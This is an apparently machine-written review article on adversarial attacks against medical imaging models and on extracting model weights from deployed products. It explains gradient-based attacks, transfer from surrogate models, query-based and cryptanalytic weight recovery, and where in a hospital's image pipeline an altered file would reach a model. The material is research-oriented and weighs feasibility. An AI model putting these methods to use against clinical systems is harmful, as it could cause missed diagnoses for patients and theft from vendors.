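# Adversarial attacks on medical imaging models and the extraction of models from deployed products

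## Medical imaging models and the two attacks

A medical imaging model is a neural network that takes an image of a patient (an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, a retinal photograph, a microscope image of tissue) and returns a result a clinician can use, such as the label "pneumonia", an outline around a tumour or a volume measurement. Its developers train it on images for which they already have the right answer. Training fixes the weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what the network computes.

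Security researchers study two attacks on medical imaging models. In the first, an attacker makes an adversarial image by altering a picture slightly so that the model's output changes but the picture looks the same to a person. In the second, called model extraction, an attacker obtains a deployed model's weights or a copy that behaves like the model. Extraction is a commercial problem for the company that trained the model, and it is a problem for patients mostly because having the weights makes adversarial images far easier to compute.

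Many of these models are on sale. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices and keeps a public list of those that use AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) gives the FDA's figure of approximately 1,450 devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 on the list in September, 1,230 of them under radiology. Mesko gives 1,451 for the year before, so the June figure appears to come from an older version of the list. The FDA finds the devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in their public summaries, and it warns on the list's page, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the list is not comprehensive. The radiology figure also leaves out imaging products that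 the FDA files under other specialties, such as ophthalmology.

### From the scanner to the decision

When a patient has a chest X-ray, the machine saves the image as a file in DICOM, the standard format and network protocol for medical images. It then sends the file to the hospital's PACS, the system that stores and distributes images. How the file gets from there to a model varies by hospital.

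*Bringing AI to the clinic* sets out a design in which the end of the examination triggers a message to the hospital's information system. That message prompts the PACS to put the X-ray on the radiologists' worklist. It also reaches the AI software, which then queries the PACS, checks that the images suit the model, and fetches them. *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment* describes a system at the University of California, San Francisco, in which the scanner sends its images to a router, which passes them to the PACS and to an on-site server that runs the models. The results go to a web application outside the clinical record, and a radiologist opens them with a button in the image viewer. *Integrating AI into radiology workflow* describes a simpler arrangement, in which the radiologist manually sends the images to the model.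 The output comes back as another DICOM object, which may be a mask over the original image, a set of display annotations, a segmentation or a structured report.

Where an attacker has to alter an image depends on how the model receives it. If the model fetches its images from the PACS, a file altered there before the model fetches it reaches both the model and the radiologist, so the alteration has to be subtle enough that the radiologist doesn't notice it. If a router sends out separate copies, altering the file in the PACS doesn't change the model's input. The attacker has to alter the image before it reaches the router, or intercept the copy on its way to the AI server. An alteration to that copy alone hardly needs to be subtle, since the radiologist will open the untouched original.

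The effect of a model's output depends on what the hospital uses the model for. One common use is triage, or sorting a queue. Annalise Enterprise CXR, one of the certified European products examined in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, looks for 124 findings on chest X-rays to order the worklist. If it wrongly clears our patient, the X-ray moves down the queue and a radiologist reads it later than they should. CAD4TB, another of these products, looks for signs of tuberculosis in the lungs to decide who needs further diagnosis, so a wrong "clear" might mean that the patient never gets the next test.

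A model can also act as a second reader, marking suspicious areas on an image that a radiologist is reading anyway. Other models take measurements, such as AI-RAD Companion Prostate MR, which outlines the prostate and estimates its volume. No one can check that estimate without measuring the volume again.

Drafting radiology reports is a newer use of these models. In June 2026 the FDA gave its breakthrough designation to First Read, an Aidoc tool that analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In November, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). With this designation, the FDA promises closer attention during review but does not give permission to sell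 the device. As of September, Mesko had found no device on the FDA's list that uses generative AI.

Europe has gone further by letting a model's output be the decision for some examinations. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that the company Vara obtained a certification in September 2026 that allows its software to report normal breast-screening examinations in 32 countries with no radiologist reviewing them directly.

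### What makes an image adversarial

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give the usual formal definition. Write $x$ for the clean image, $y$ for its correct label, $f_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ for the alteration. The altered image $\hat{x}$ is adversarial if

$$\hat{x} = x + \delta, \qquad f_\theta(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad d(x, \hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon.$$

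Here $d$ is a measure of the distance between two images. The survey mostly uses the largest change to any single pixel, so $\varepsilon$, the perturbation size, is the most that any pixel may change. Its effect depends on the intensity scale: $\varepsilon = 1$ permits a change of one grey level on a scale from 0 to 255, but on a scale from 0 to 1 it permits replacing the X-ray with any other image.

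The formula uses a small $\varepsilon$ as a proxy for "looks the same to a person". Checking that assumption requires a test with people.

As written, the definition covers an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label $t$ in advance and requires $f_\theta(\hat{x}) = t$. If a model has only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same because there is only one wrong label. *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a chest X-ray that a model labels healthy with 99.6% confidence. After a faint noise pattern is added, the same model labels it pneumonia with 99.9% confidence.

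How hard it is to find such a pattern depends on what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel changes. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error.

An attacker with partial knowledge (the grey-box and black-box settings) lacks the model's weights, but knows something about its design or training data, or can send it images and observe the outputs. Such an attacker can train a surrogate model, compute an adversarial image on it, and hope that the image transfers, meaning it also works on the real target. Levy and colleagues write that an attacker with full knowledge can guarantee success with little difficulty, while one who knows only the training data has no guarantee.

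Model extraction gives an attacker with partial knowledge of a model something close to full knowledge. The attacker may read the weights directly from a file or a computer's memory, or may send the model many images, record the answers, and train a new network to reproduce them. The second method yields a copy whose weights differ from the original's, so the natural measure of success is agreement, the share of test images on which both give the same answer. High agreement doesn't by itself ensure that adversarial images made with the copy will also fool the original, because two networks can agree on ordinary X-rays and still make different errors when the pixels are altered.

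### Forged images are a different problem

Pasting a tumour into a scan of a healthy lung, or painting out a real one, changes the medical content of the image. A competent radiologist will see a tumour in the first case and miss it in the second, and so, probably, will any competent model. The forger needs no knowledge of the model and may not care whether the hospital has one. An adversarial image of a healthy lung keeps the medical content the same, so the radiologist still sees a healthy lung and only the model, perhaps only that particular model, gets it wrong.

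Writers on the subject often treat forged and adversarial images as the same thing. Levy and colleagues list several motives for attacking a medical imaging model, including insurance fraud by inserting a lesion into a brain MRI and jumping the queue by making a bone fracture look slightly larger. Both seem to be forgeries, since an insurer or a doctor has to believe the image. Their other examples, making the model miss a lesion or suggest a wrong diagnosis to a radiologist, are adversarial attacks. A study finding that inserted tumours fooled radiologists is therefore evidence about forgery. For adversarial images, the questions are instead whether anyone can spot the alteration and whether a doctor who reads the image correctly will defer to a model that misreads it.

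For both attacks, the attacker needs to be able to change a file in the hospital's systems or create the original image, so evidence about break-ins is relevant to both.

### What a product leaves in the buyer's hands

US regulation divides medical software into standalone programs and programs built into a hardware device, according to the Congressional Research Service. A finer division, based on where the model's weights are physically stored, is more useful for understanding extraction.

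| Form | Where the model runs | What the buyer holds | Route to a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | On the phone, or on the vendor's server behind the app | If on the phone, the model file | Reading the file out of the app |
| Scanner or workstation | Inside the equipment | A machine with the weights somewhere in it | Getting past the machine's protections |
| Hospital server | On a computer in the hospital | An installation that the hospital's own staff administer | Reading the disk or the memory |
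| Cloud service | On the vendor's computers | An account and the answers it returns | Sending queries and training a copy |

A buyer who holds a model's weights may not be able to read them, because the vendor can encrypt the model file or tie it to a particular machine. In an ordinary installation, though, the software has to decrypt the weights to use them, so at some point they are in the memory of a computer that the buyer controls. Most research on how much work it takes to extract them has been on phone apps, which anyone can download. A cloud service reveals much less, and the vendor can reduce this further by returning only hard labels, meaning the top class without probabilities.

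The buyer and the attacker are also usually different people. A phone app costs little or nothing and is supplied with few questions asked, but a hospital product requires a contract, an installation visit and often a large payment. The realistic attacker of a hospital product is therefore an employee, a contractor or an intruder on the hospital's network, and only rarely a customer.

It would help to know how many products use each form of deployment. van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, recorded this, among other things, for 100 products with the European CE mark, from 54 vendors. They used the vendors' own specifications, which can show where a product runs but not how well its weights are protected. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, followed up with 173 products, but they studied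 the published evidence on whether the products work.

### The claim and its four links

Levy and colleagues make the strong claim that the model under attack is "usually a part of an AI product which can be purchased" by the attacker and then extracted. If they are right, serious attackers normally have full knowledge of the model, and the alarming results from laboratories where researchers had the weights apply to hospitals. Otherwise, those results show a worst case that few attackers will achieve.

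Levy and colleagues claim that the model comes inside a product, that an attacker can buy the product, and that the attacker can then extract the model. The first claim is plainly right, given well over a thousand authorised devices. For the extraction, they cite six works that, judging by their titles, are general studies of model stealing through the query interfaces of online services, the timing of computations, and traces that a program leaves on a shared graphics processor. None of the titles mentions a medical product. The claim could still be right, since a medical network is built much like any other, but the word "usually" in their sentence depends on how products ship and how well vendors protect them, and the citations don't establish that. Dong and colleagues sound less sure, remarking in passing that it is difficult to imagine how anyone would put such attacks into operation.

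An attacker who buys a product must complete four steps to harm a patient: obtain the model or a good enough copy, compute the change to the image, place the altered image in the clinical workflow, and change a decision with it. The attack fails if any step fails, and studies of one step generally assume that the others succeed.

Copying experiments and studies of shipped software provide evidence on whether an attacker can obtain the model. Copying experiments train a network on a model's answers and measure how closely it comes to match that model, which the experimenters have usually trained themselves. Studies of shipped software examine real products for the model's weights, so they are the most direct evidence on whether an attacker can get the model by buying the product. An attacker can skip this step by using a surrogate model, but the result is less certain.

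Researchers have studied computing the change far more than any other step. Their work covers the mathematics, laboratory attacks and tests of defences, including the five defences that Levy and colleagues tried to break. Hospital images make this step easier in one way, because an attacker who already has the file can alter the pixels directly. Fooling a car's camera requires a physical object that still works from different angles and in changing light. Attacking a phone app that photographs the skin is more like fooling the car's camera than altering a hospital file.

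Hospital intrusion tests and records of real incidents are the relevant evidence on whether an attacker could place the image. Levy and colleagues list three ways into a PACS: over the internet, over the hospital's Wi-Fi and by physical access. They also report that more than 500 healthcare organisations reported breaches in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people. But such a breach typically shows that somebody could read records, while the attack requires writing to the right file before the model processes it. The same paper calls the PACS a closed system, in contrast to face recognition or malware detection, where the attacker usually supplies the input. That contrast weakens if the attacker is the patient holding the phone, or a clinic that submits its own images with a claim for payment, because neither needs to break in.

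Whether an attack changes a decision depends on the model's job. The evidence comes from reader studies, in which clinicians look at altered images or wrong model outputs, and from regulatory texts, which determine which uses may go ahead without a human reader. When the model serves as a second reader, a false alarm takes up some of a radiologist's time and may lead to a further scan for the patient. In breast screening where no radiologist looks at the examinations that the software reports as normal, a cancer the model misses goes undetected until the next screening round or until the patient has symptoms.

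## The mathematics of adversarial images and of model copying

Over a small enough range of images, most neural networks behave like a linear formula that multiplies each pixel by a slope and adds up the results. An attacker who knows these slopes can compute an adversarial image. Measuring enough of them from outside the network can also, in principle, allow an attacker to work out the network's weights.

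### How tiny changes add up

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for an alteration $\delta$ that makes the loss as large as possible, with no pixel changing by more than $\varepsilon$. For a small alteration to an image of $d$ pixels,

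$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$, or how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

Each pixel has its own term in the sum and its own limit, so the attacker can settle them one at a time. Where $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is to brighten the pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. Where it's negative, the best choice is to darken the pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. Every term then equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$, and the loss rises by $\varepsilon\sum|g_i|$. As far as the approximation holds, no other alteration within the limit does better. (The sum depends on the image as well as the model, and one explanation of why medical images might be easy targets is that their gradients are large.)

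Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this argument into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the list of the $g_i$, and "sign" replaces each of them with $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker needs the weights because computing the gradient means passing the error backwards through the network, layer by layer. This is done once, while training repeats the same operation millions of times. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label $t$ instead subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the sign of the gradient of $L(\theta, x, t)$, which makes the model more likely to output $t$.

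### A worked example

The simplest case is a logistic model, which computes a score $s = w\cdot x + b$ and turns it into a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Suppose the model detects pneumonia in X-rays of 256 by 256 pixels (65,536 in all), with intensities from 0 to 1. Suppose also that every weight in $w$ is either $+0.005$ or $-0.005$, and that the model assigns the healthy patient's X-ray a pneumonia probability of 0.12, which corresponds to a score of $-1.99$.

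Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by $\varepsilon = 0.01$, about two and a half grey levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Changing one pixel moves the score by only $0.01 \times 0.005 = 0.00005$. But if the attacker raises every pixel with a positive weight and lowers every pixel with a negative weight, all 65,536 changes increase the score. Together they raise it by 3.28, to 1.28, which makes the probability of pneumonia 0.78.

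If the attacker picks the directions at random, the contributions mostly cancel. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it is $256 \times 0.00005$, or about 0.013, and the probability is still 0.12 to two decimal places. To get a typical shift of 3.28 from random noise, the attacker would have to change each pixel by 2.56 on a scale that ends at 1. A model can therefore classify images from a noisy scanner correctly and still fail on a much fainter pattern that someone has computed.

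Goodfellow and colleagues write the aligned shift as $\varepsilon$ times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. Whether larger images are easier to attack therefore depends on the weights too. A model trained on larger images may well have smaller weights, and if they shrank in inverse proportion to the number of pixels, the attacker would gain nothing from the larger image. The example also slightly overstates the shift an attacker can produce, because a black pixel can't get any darker, and X-rays often have a lot of black background.

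The method is exact for a logistic model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on altered ones. They needed $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on a scale from 0 to 1, a change that anyone would notice, although the digits remain readable. It had to be this large because the images, from the standard MNIST collection of digits, have only 784 pixels each, so there are far fewer contributions to add up than in a photograph. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, by altering a photograph by about one grey level per pixel.

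The logistic result mattered because it counted against researchers' suspicion that adversarial images came from the extreme nonlinearity of neural networks. The logistic model has no nonlinearity of that kind, and it still failed almost completely.

### Where real networks depart from the linear picture

Most image networks are built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(z, 0)$, so it either outputs zero, in which case it is off, or outputs the sum unchanged. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the whole network is a single linear formula. When the image changes enough to switch a neuron, the network computes a different linear formula, with a different gradient.

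The argument above is therefore exact if the clean image and the altered one lie in the same linear region, but they generally don't. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found the two images in different regions. It also found more switches between regions along the direction of the fast gradient sign method than along random directions, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the linear explanation.

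The attack's success rates also seem inconsistent with a linear model. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which the one-step attack produced error rates of about 63% to 69% for every $\varepsilon$ from 2 to 32 grey levels. In a linear model, a change sixteen times as large would shift the output sixteen times as far, and almost every photograph would be misclassified.

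So the linear argument seems right about why small changes can add up to a large one, but the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide to what happens further away. The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each of them. This is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test of a model's robustness:

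$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

$x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the size of a step, usually a good deal smaller than $\varepsilon$. $\Pi$ is the projection, which undoes any change that has gone too far. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) it enforces two limits: the total change must stay within $\varepsilon$, and the result must still be a valid image. For a limit on each pixel, this just means clipping every pixel to the allowed range. (Mądry and colleagues print $x$ inside the gradient where the formula above has $x^{(k)}$. The version in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which still calls this the standard benchmark attack, takes the gradient at the current step.)

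The loss now has many local maxima, and the attacker might get stuck at a low one. Mądry and colleagues checked how often that happens by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final values were nearly the same every time, with no outliers. The alterations differed, though, with angles between them close to 90°, and some pointed against the gradient at the clean image.

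They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but admit that an isolated, much higher peak could exist. They tested small images (MNIST digits and the 32-by-32 photographs in CIFAR-10), so it's a guess that the same holds for a full-size X-ray. If it does, an attacker with the weights doesn't need luck, and a defender can't solve the problem by finding a single bad pattern and filtering it out.

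### Why adversarial images can transfer

An attacker without the weights has to compute the gradient on a surrogate model. In the linear example, suppose the surrogate's weights have the same magnitudes as the target's, but their signs match on only a fraction $p$ of the pixels. The matching pixels move the target's score in the direction the attacker wants and the others move it back, so the net shift is $3.28 \times (2p - 1)$.

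If the signs match on 90% of the pixels, the target's probability of pneumonia still rises from 0.12 to 0.65. At 60% it reaches only 0.21, and the attacker would have to triple $\varepsilon$ to get past 0.5. At 50% the surrogate's signs are no better than random guesses.

Goodfellow and colleagues give essentially this explanation. To fool the target model, an alteration needs only to be large enough and to point in roughly the same direction as the model's gradient. They suggest that networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. A model's decision boundary is the set of images for which two labels tie for the highest score. If two models have similar boundaries, an alteration that moves an image across one will often move it across the other.

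Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear explanation with images that fooled a deep network. A simple linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network on 54.6% of them. A radial basis function network, which is far from linear because its neurons respond only to images close to a stored example, did so on 16.0%. Much of that gap arose because the radial basis function network made fewer mistakes overall. Among images that both models in a pair got wrong, the linear classifier agreed with the deep network on 84.6% and the radial basis function network on 54.3%. This difference still favours the linear explanation, but that explanation doesn't account for the substantial agreement between the deep network and the radial basis function network.

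Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a second version of a network to resist attack. Images computed on the resistant version fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time, compared with 89.4% for images computed on the ordinary network itself. Images computed on the ordinary network fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time. This is slightly higher than the 17.9% they got by attacking the resistant version with its own gradient, which would always be the best gradient to use if the linear picture were accurate.

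How well adversarial images transfer between medical networks can vary widely. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured transfer by the fall in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks diseased cases above healthy ones (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They trained targets on small sets of images and surrogates on separate, larger ones. When both models for retinal photographs started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, the target's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13, meaning that it ranked the healthy case above the diseased one in most pairs. When both started from random weights, the AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.60.

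The second target performed poorly even before the attack, so its performance could not fall much. But a randomly initialized model for tissue slides had a respectable AUC of 0.81, which dropped only to 0.78. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a shared starting point may make the decision boundaries more alike. The mathematics doesn't determine how alike two given models will be, so an attacker who relies on transfer has to try the attack on the target to learn the result.

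### Solving for the weights

An exact copy of the target removes this uncertainty because it has the same gradient at every input. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) list making adversarial inputs as one of the things that model extraction enables.

For a logistic model, an exact copy takes only school algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, start from the fact that anyone can undo the step from score to probability. If the model returns probability $q$ for an input $x$, then

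$$w\cdot x + b = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

The attacker knows $x$ and $q$, so this is a linear equation in the unknown weights and the constant $b$. A model with $d$ inputs has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ queries are enough if none of the equations follows from the others. For example, the attacker can submit an all-black image, which gives $b$, and then one image per pixel with only that pixel white, each of which gives $b$ plus that pixel's weight.

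Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy models trained on small tables of data. The copies agreed with the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than a billionth. They also trained a digit classifier on Amazon's prediction service, as a stand-in for a victim's model, and copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The attack would take 65,537 queries on our pneumonia model, or under two hours at Amazon's speed of about a tenth of a second per query.

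The attack needs precise probabilities. Near a probability of 0.12, turning one pixel from black to white changes the probability by about 0.0005, so a product that displays whole percentages would show no change. The attacker would have to alter many pixels at once and send more queries.

The same approach extends to small neural networks, but the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to fit them by gradient descent, which may arrive at a wrong solution. For a network with 20 hidden neurons (those between input and output) and 2,225 unknowns, Tramèr and colleagues made a copy that agreed with the original on 98.17% of test data after 1,112 queries and 99.96% after 11,125. Solving equations this way is more or less the same as training a copy on the model's answers, which is how experimenters copy medical models.

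When a service returned only hard labels, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Exact recovery of ReLU networks

Cryptographers have since found a way to recover a ReLU network's weights without guessing. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose raw output is

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j a_j \max(w_j\cdot x + b_j,\, 0).$$

If the attacker sends a series of images along a straight line and plots the output, the plot consists of straight pieces that meet at kinks, where a neuron switches on or off. Neuron $j$ contributes $a_j w_j$ to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. The rest of the gradient is the same on both sides of the neuron's kink, so subtracting the gradient on the off side from the gradient on the on side leaves $a_j w_j$, which is the neuron's weights $w_j$ times an unknown number $a_j$.

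The next layer's weights can absorb the size of that number, so only its sign matters. The sign determines on which side of its boundary the neuron is active, and finding the signs has been the hard part. Once the attacker has the whole layer, they can compute its outputs and repeat the procedure on the next one.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov introduced this kind of attack in 2020. It needed a manageable number of queries, but the time to find the signs grew exponentially with the size of the network. A 2024 method reduced this to polynomial time, which grows far more slowly. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) then completed the whole attack on trained networks with many layers. All three methods assume that the attacker sees the raw outputs.

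When a model returns only hard labels, the attacker can see only where the label changes. The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can find points on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between two images with different labels, then measure the boundary's orientation on each side of a bend.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, gave the first attack of this kind that in theory produces an equivalent copy, and reported that it takes several hours for a network with 100,000 parameters. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, pointed out that the demonstrations used networks with at most four neurons and that the running time was exponential.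 Such a small network can have 100,000 parameters because a single neuron connected to every pixel of a large image has tens of thousands of weights.

Carlini and colleagues reduced the hard-label attack to polynomial time in theory. In their experiments, however, they left out the time needed to sort the measured bends by neuron, and for trained networks they took information from inside the model that a real attacker would have to measure.

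*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the sorting would take 847 hours for 2,000 bends, and gives a method that takes about a minute. The method was used to recover the convolution layers of LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network from the 1990s, in 12.65 hours. (A convolution layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and most medical imaging models have many of them.) The recovery took about thirteen times as many queries as an earlier attack on a LeNet-5 that returned raw outputs. Hiding the probabilities therefore makes exact recovery harder but does not prevent it.

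*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questioned whether the polynomial claim holds for every network. It showed that a single neuron that is almost always on can stop the attack, because the attacker has to catch it switching, which becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. The paper's solution is to recover such a neuron's weights together with those of the next layer.

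In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the first complete hard-label attack on trained deep networks using only queries. They recovered every neuron except those that were on for at most 1% of random-noise inputs, and the copies agreed with the originals on at least 98% of such inputs. A neuron that rarely switches on for noise might switch on often for real digits, so agreement on real images could be lower.

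Until recently, attacks on convolutional networks also assumed that the attacker knew the architecture. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed that the attacker can work out the architecture from the same measurements, because the pattern of zeros in a recovered set of weights shows which part of the image affects a neuron. They recovered the exact architecture of every network they tried, all of which had two or three convolution layers.

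| Attack | Attacker sees | Network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Probabilities | One hidden layer, 2,225 parameters | 11,125 |
| Liu and colleagues | Raw outputs | Two small convolution layers and a fully connected one | 1.5 million |
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Hard labels | Convolution layers of LeNet-5, 2,550 weights | 2.1 billion |
| Ito and colleagues | Hard labels | Four hidden layers, about 13,500 parameters | 5.3 billion |
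| Ito and colleagues | Hard labels | Six hidden layers, about 14,100 parameters | 106 billion |

### The distance to a clinical model

DenseNet-121, one of the two designs that Bortsova and colleagues attacked, has 121 layers and about eight million parameters. The largest network in the table has six hidden layers and about 14,100 parameters. Ito and colleagues needed twenty times as many queries for six hidden layers as for four, with hardly any more parameters, so the added depth seems to account for the increase. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, though, and a polynomial attack can still be infeasible in practice.

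The networks that these attacks recovered also differ in design from DenseNet-121. Each of their layers feeds only the next, while DenseNet-121 also passes a layer's output to many later ones. Some newer imaging models are transformers, which rely on a different operation called attention. Cryptographers have begun to study the extraction of attention models too, and *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) cites a paper on it.

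The way a clinical product receives images is probably a bigger obstacle. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any list of numbers, to many decimal places, and that the network computes with high precision, because the attack has to locate each bend very accurately. But a DICOM file usually stores whole-number pixel values. The product may then resize the image, rescale its brightness and reject anything that doesn't look like a chest X-ray, which would exclude most of the attack's queries because they look like static.

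At a tenth of a second per query, 5.3 billion queries sent one after another would take about 17 years, and 106 billion would take more than 300. An attacker running the software on their own computer could go much faster, but could also look for the weights in the computer's memory. Exact recovery through queries therefore doesn't look practical for clinical models at present, although it has gone from four neurons to about a hundred in two years.

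An attacker who only wants adversarial images doesn't need the exact weights. In the linear example, a surrogate whose weights have the same sign as the target's on a little over 80% of the pixels is enough to push the probability past 0.5. No theorem gives the number of queries needed to copy a deep network well enough for this purpose.

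## Laboratory attacks with full knowledge of the model

An attacker who has a model's exact weights does not need a surrogate model. Researchers can study this case by training or downloading a medical model and attacking it.

### Three classifiers and a patch

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues built three classifiers modelled on leading systems of the time. One detected diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) in retinal photographs, one pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Each was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet photographs and then trained further on public medical images.

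The models correctly classified 91.0% of unaltered retinal test images, 94.9% of X-rays and 87.6% of skin images. After 20 steps of projected gradient descent with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, accuracy fell to 0% for all three models, and their average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%. Finlayson and colleagues don't state the intensity scale. This $\varepsilon$ is about five grey levels out of 255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two and a half on a scale from −1 to 1, which is also common. They describe the changes as imperceptible but didn't test this with readers.

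They also tried a visible patch that covers part of the picture, optimised over the whole training set and over many positions and rotations so that it would work on any image. Accuracy fell to 0.3% or less on all three tasks. As a control, they pasted in a patch made from the real image that the model had assigned most confidently to the wrong class. Accuracy on X-rays then stayed at 92.1%, but their AUC dropped from 0.94 to 0.54, and the AUC for skin images dropped from 0.86 to 0.48. The control patch therefore left two of the three models ranking patients about as well as chance, while the optimised patch reversed the ranking.

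Finlayson and colleagues were mainly concerned with fraud. Suppose an insurer pays for skin surgery only if a model confirms the melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could submit a photograph of somebody else's melanoma, but the insurer could detect this by comparing it with the patient's earlier images, since retinas, X-rays and skin are distinctive enough to match. An adversarial image would pass that check because it's still a picture of the right patient.

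### Are medical models easier to fool?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), Ma, Niu and colleagues used the same three tasks, again with ResNet-50, to look for the smallest change to an image that would fool the model. They varied $\varepsilon$ from 0.2/255 to 5/255. At 1/255 the models' accuracy was as follows.

| Task | No attack | Fast gradient sign method | Projected gradient descent |
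|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 91.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 94.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 30.0% | 0.4% |

Even at 0.3/255, projected gradient descent left the X-ray model right on only 0.56% of images. Changes this small may not survive in practice. Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1 and don't state which scale $\varepsilon$ refers to, so 1/255 is either one grey level or half of one. Either way, 0.3/255 is finer than an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, and saving the altered picture would round most of the change away. (DICOM files often have 4,096 levels or more, so they would preserve more of it.)

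The X-ray model also seems to have been weak before any attack, with an AUC of 0.61, while Finlayson and colleagues' model reached 0.94 on the same task. You would expect high accuracy with a low AUC if most of the test images were healthy and the model classified nearly all images as healthy.

Ma and colleagues conclude that much smaller changes can fool medical models than models for ordinary photographs, which they say often need more than 8/255. But that figure comes from another group's targeted attacks, which force the model to give one particular label. Ma and colleagues used untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label. The two kinds of attack are equivalent when a model has only two labels, but ImageNet models choose among 1,000, which makes targeted attacks much harder. Goodfellow and colleagues had already changed GoogLeNet's answer by altering pixels by about one grey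 level. The real gap is therefore probably smaller than eightfold.

A more direct comparison supports the same conclusion, although it covers only a few example images. Ma and colleagues altered each image step by step along two directions, one from the model's own gradient and one from surrogate models, and plotted the loss. The loss rose very steeply around the medical images and stayed fairly flat around the photographs.

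One of their two explanations is texture. When they mapped the gradient across each picture, some medical images had large values over a much wider area than the photographs did, which gives an attacker more pixels where a small change matters. They accept that texture is only part of the explanation, since many photographs are highly textured too.

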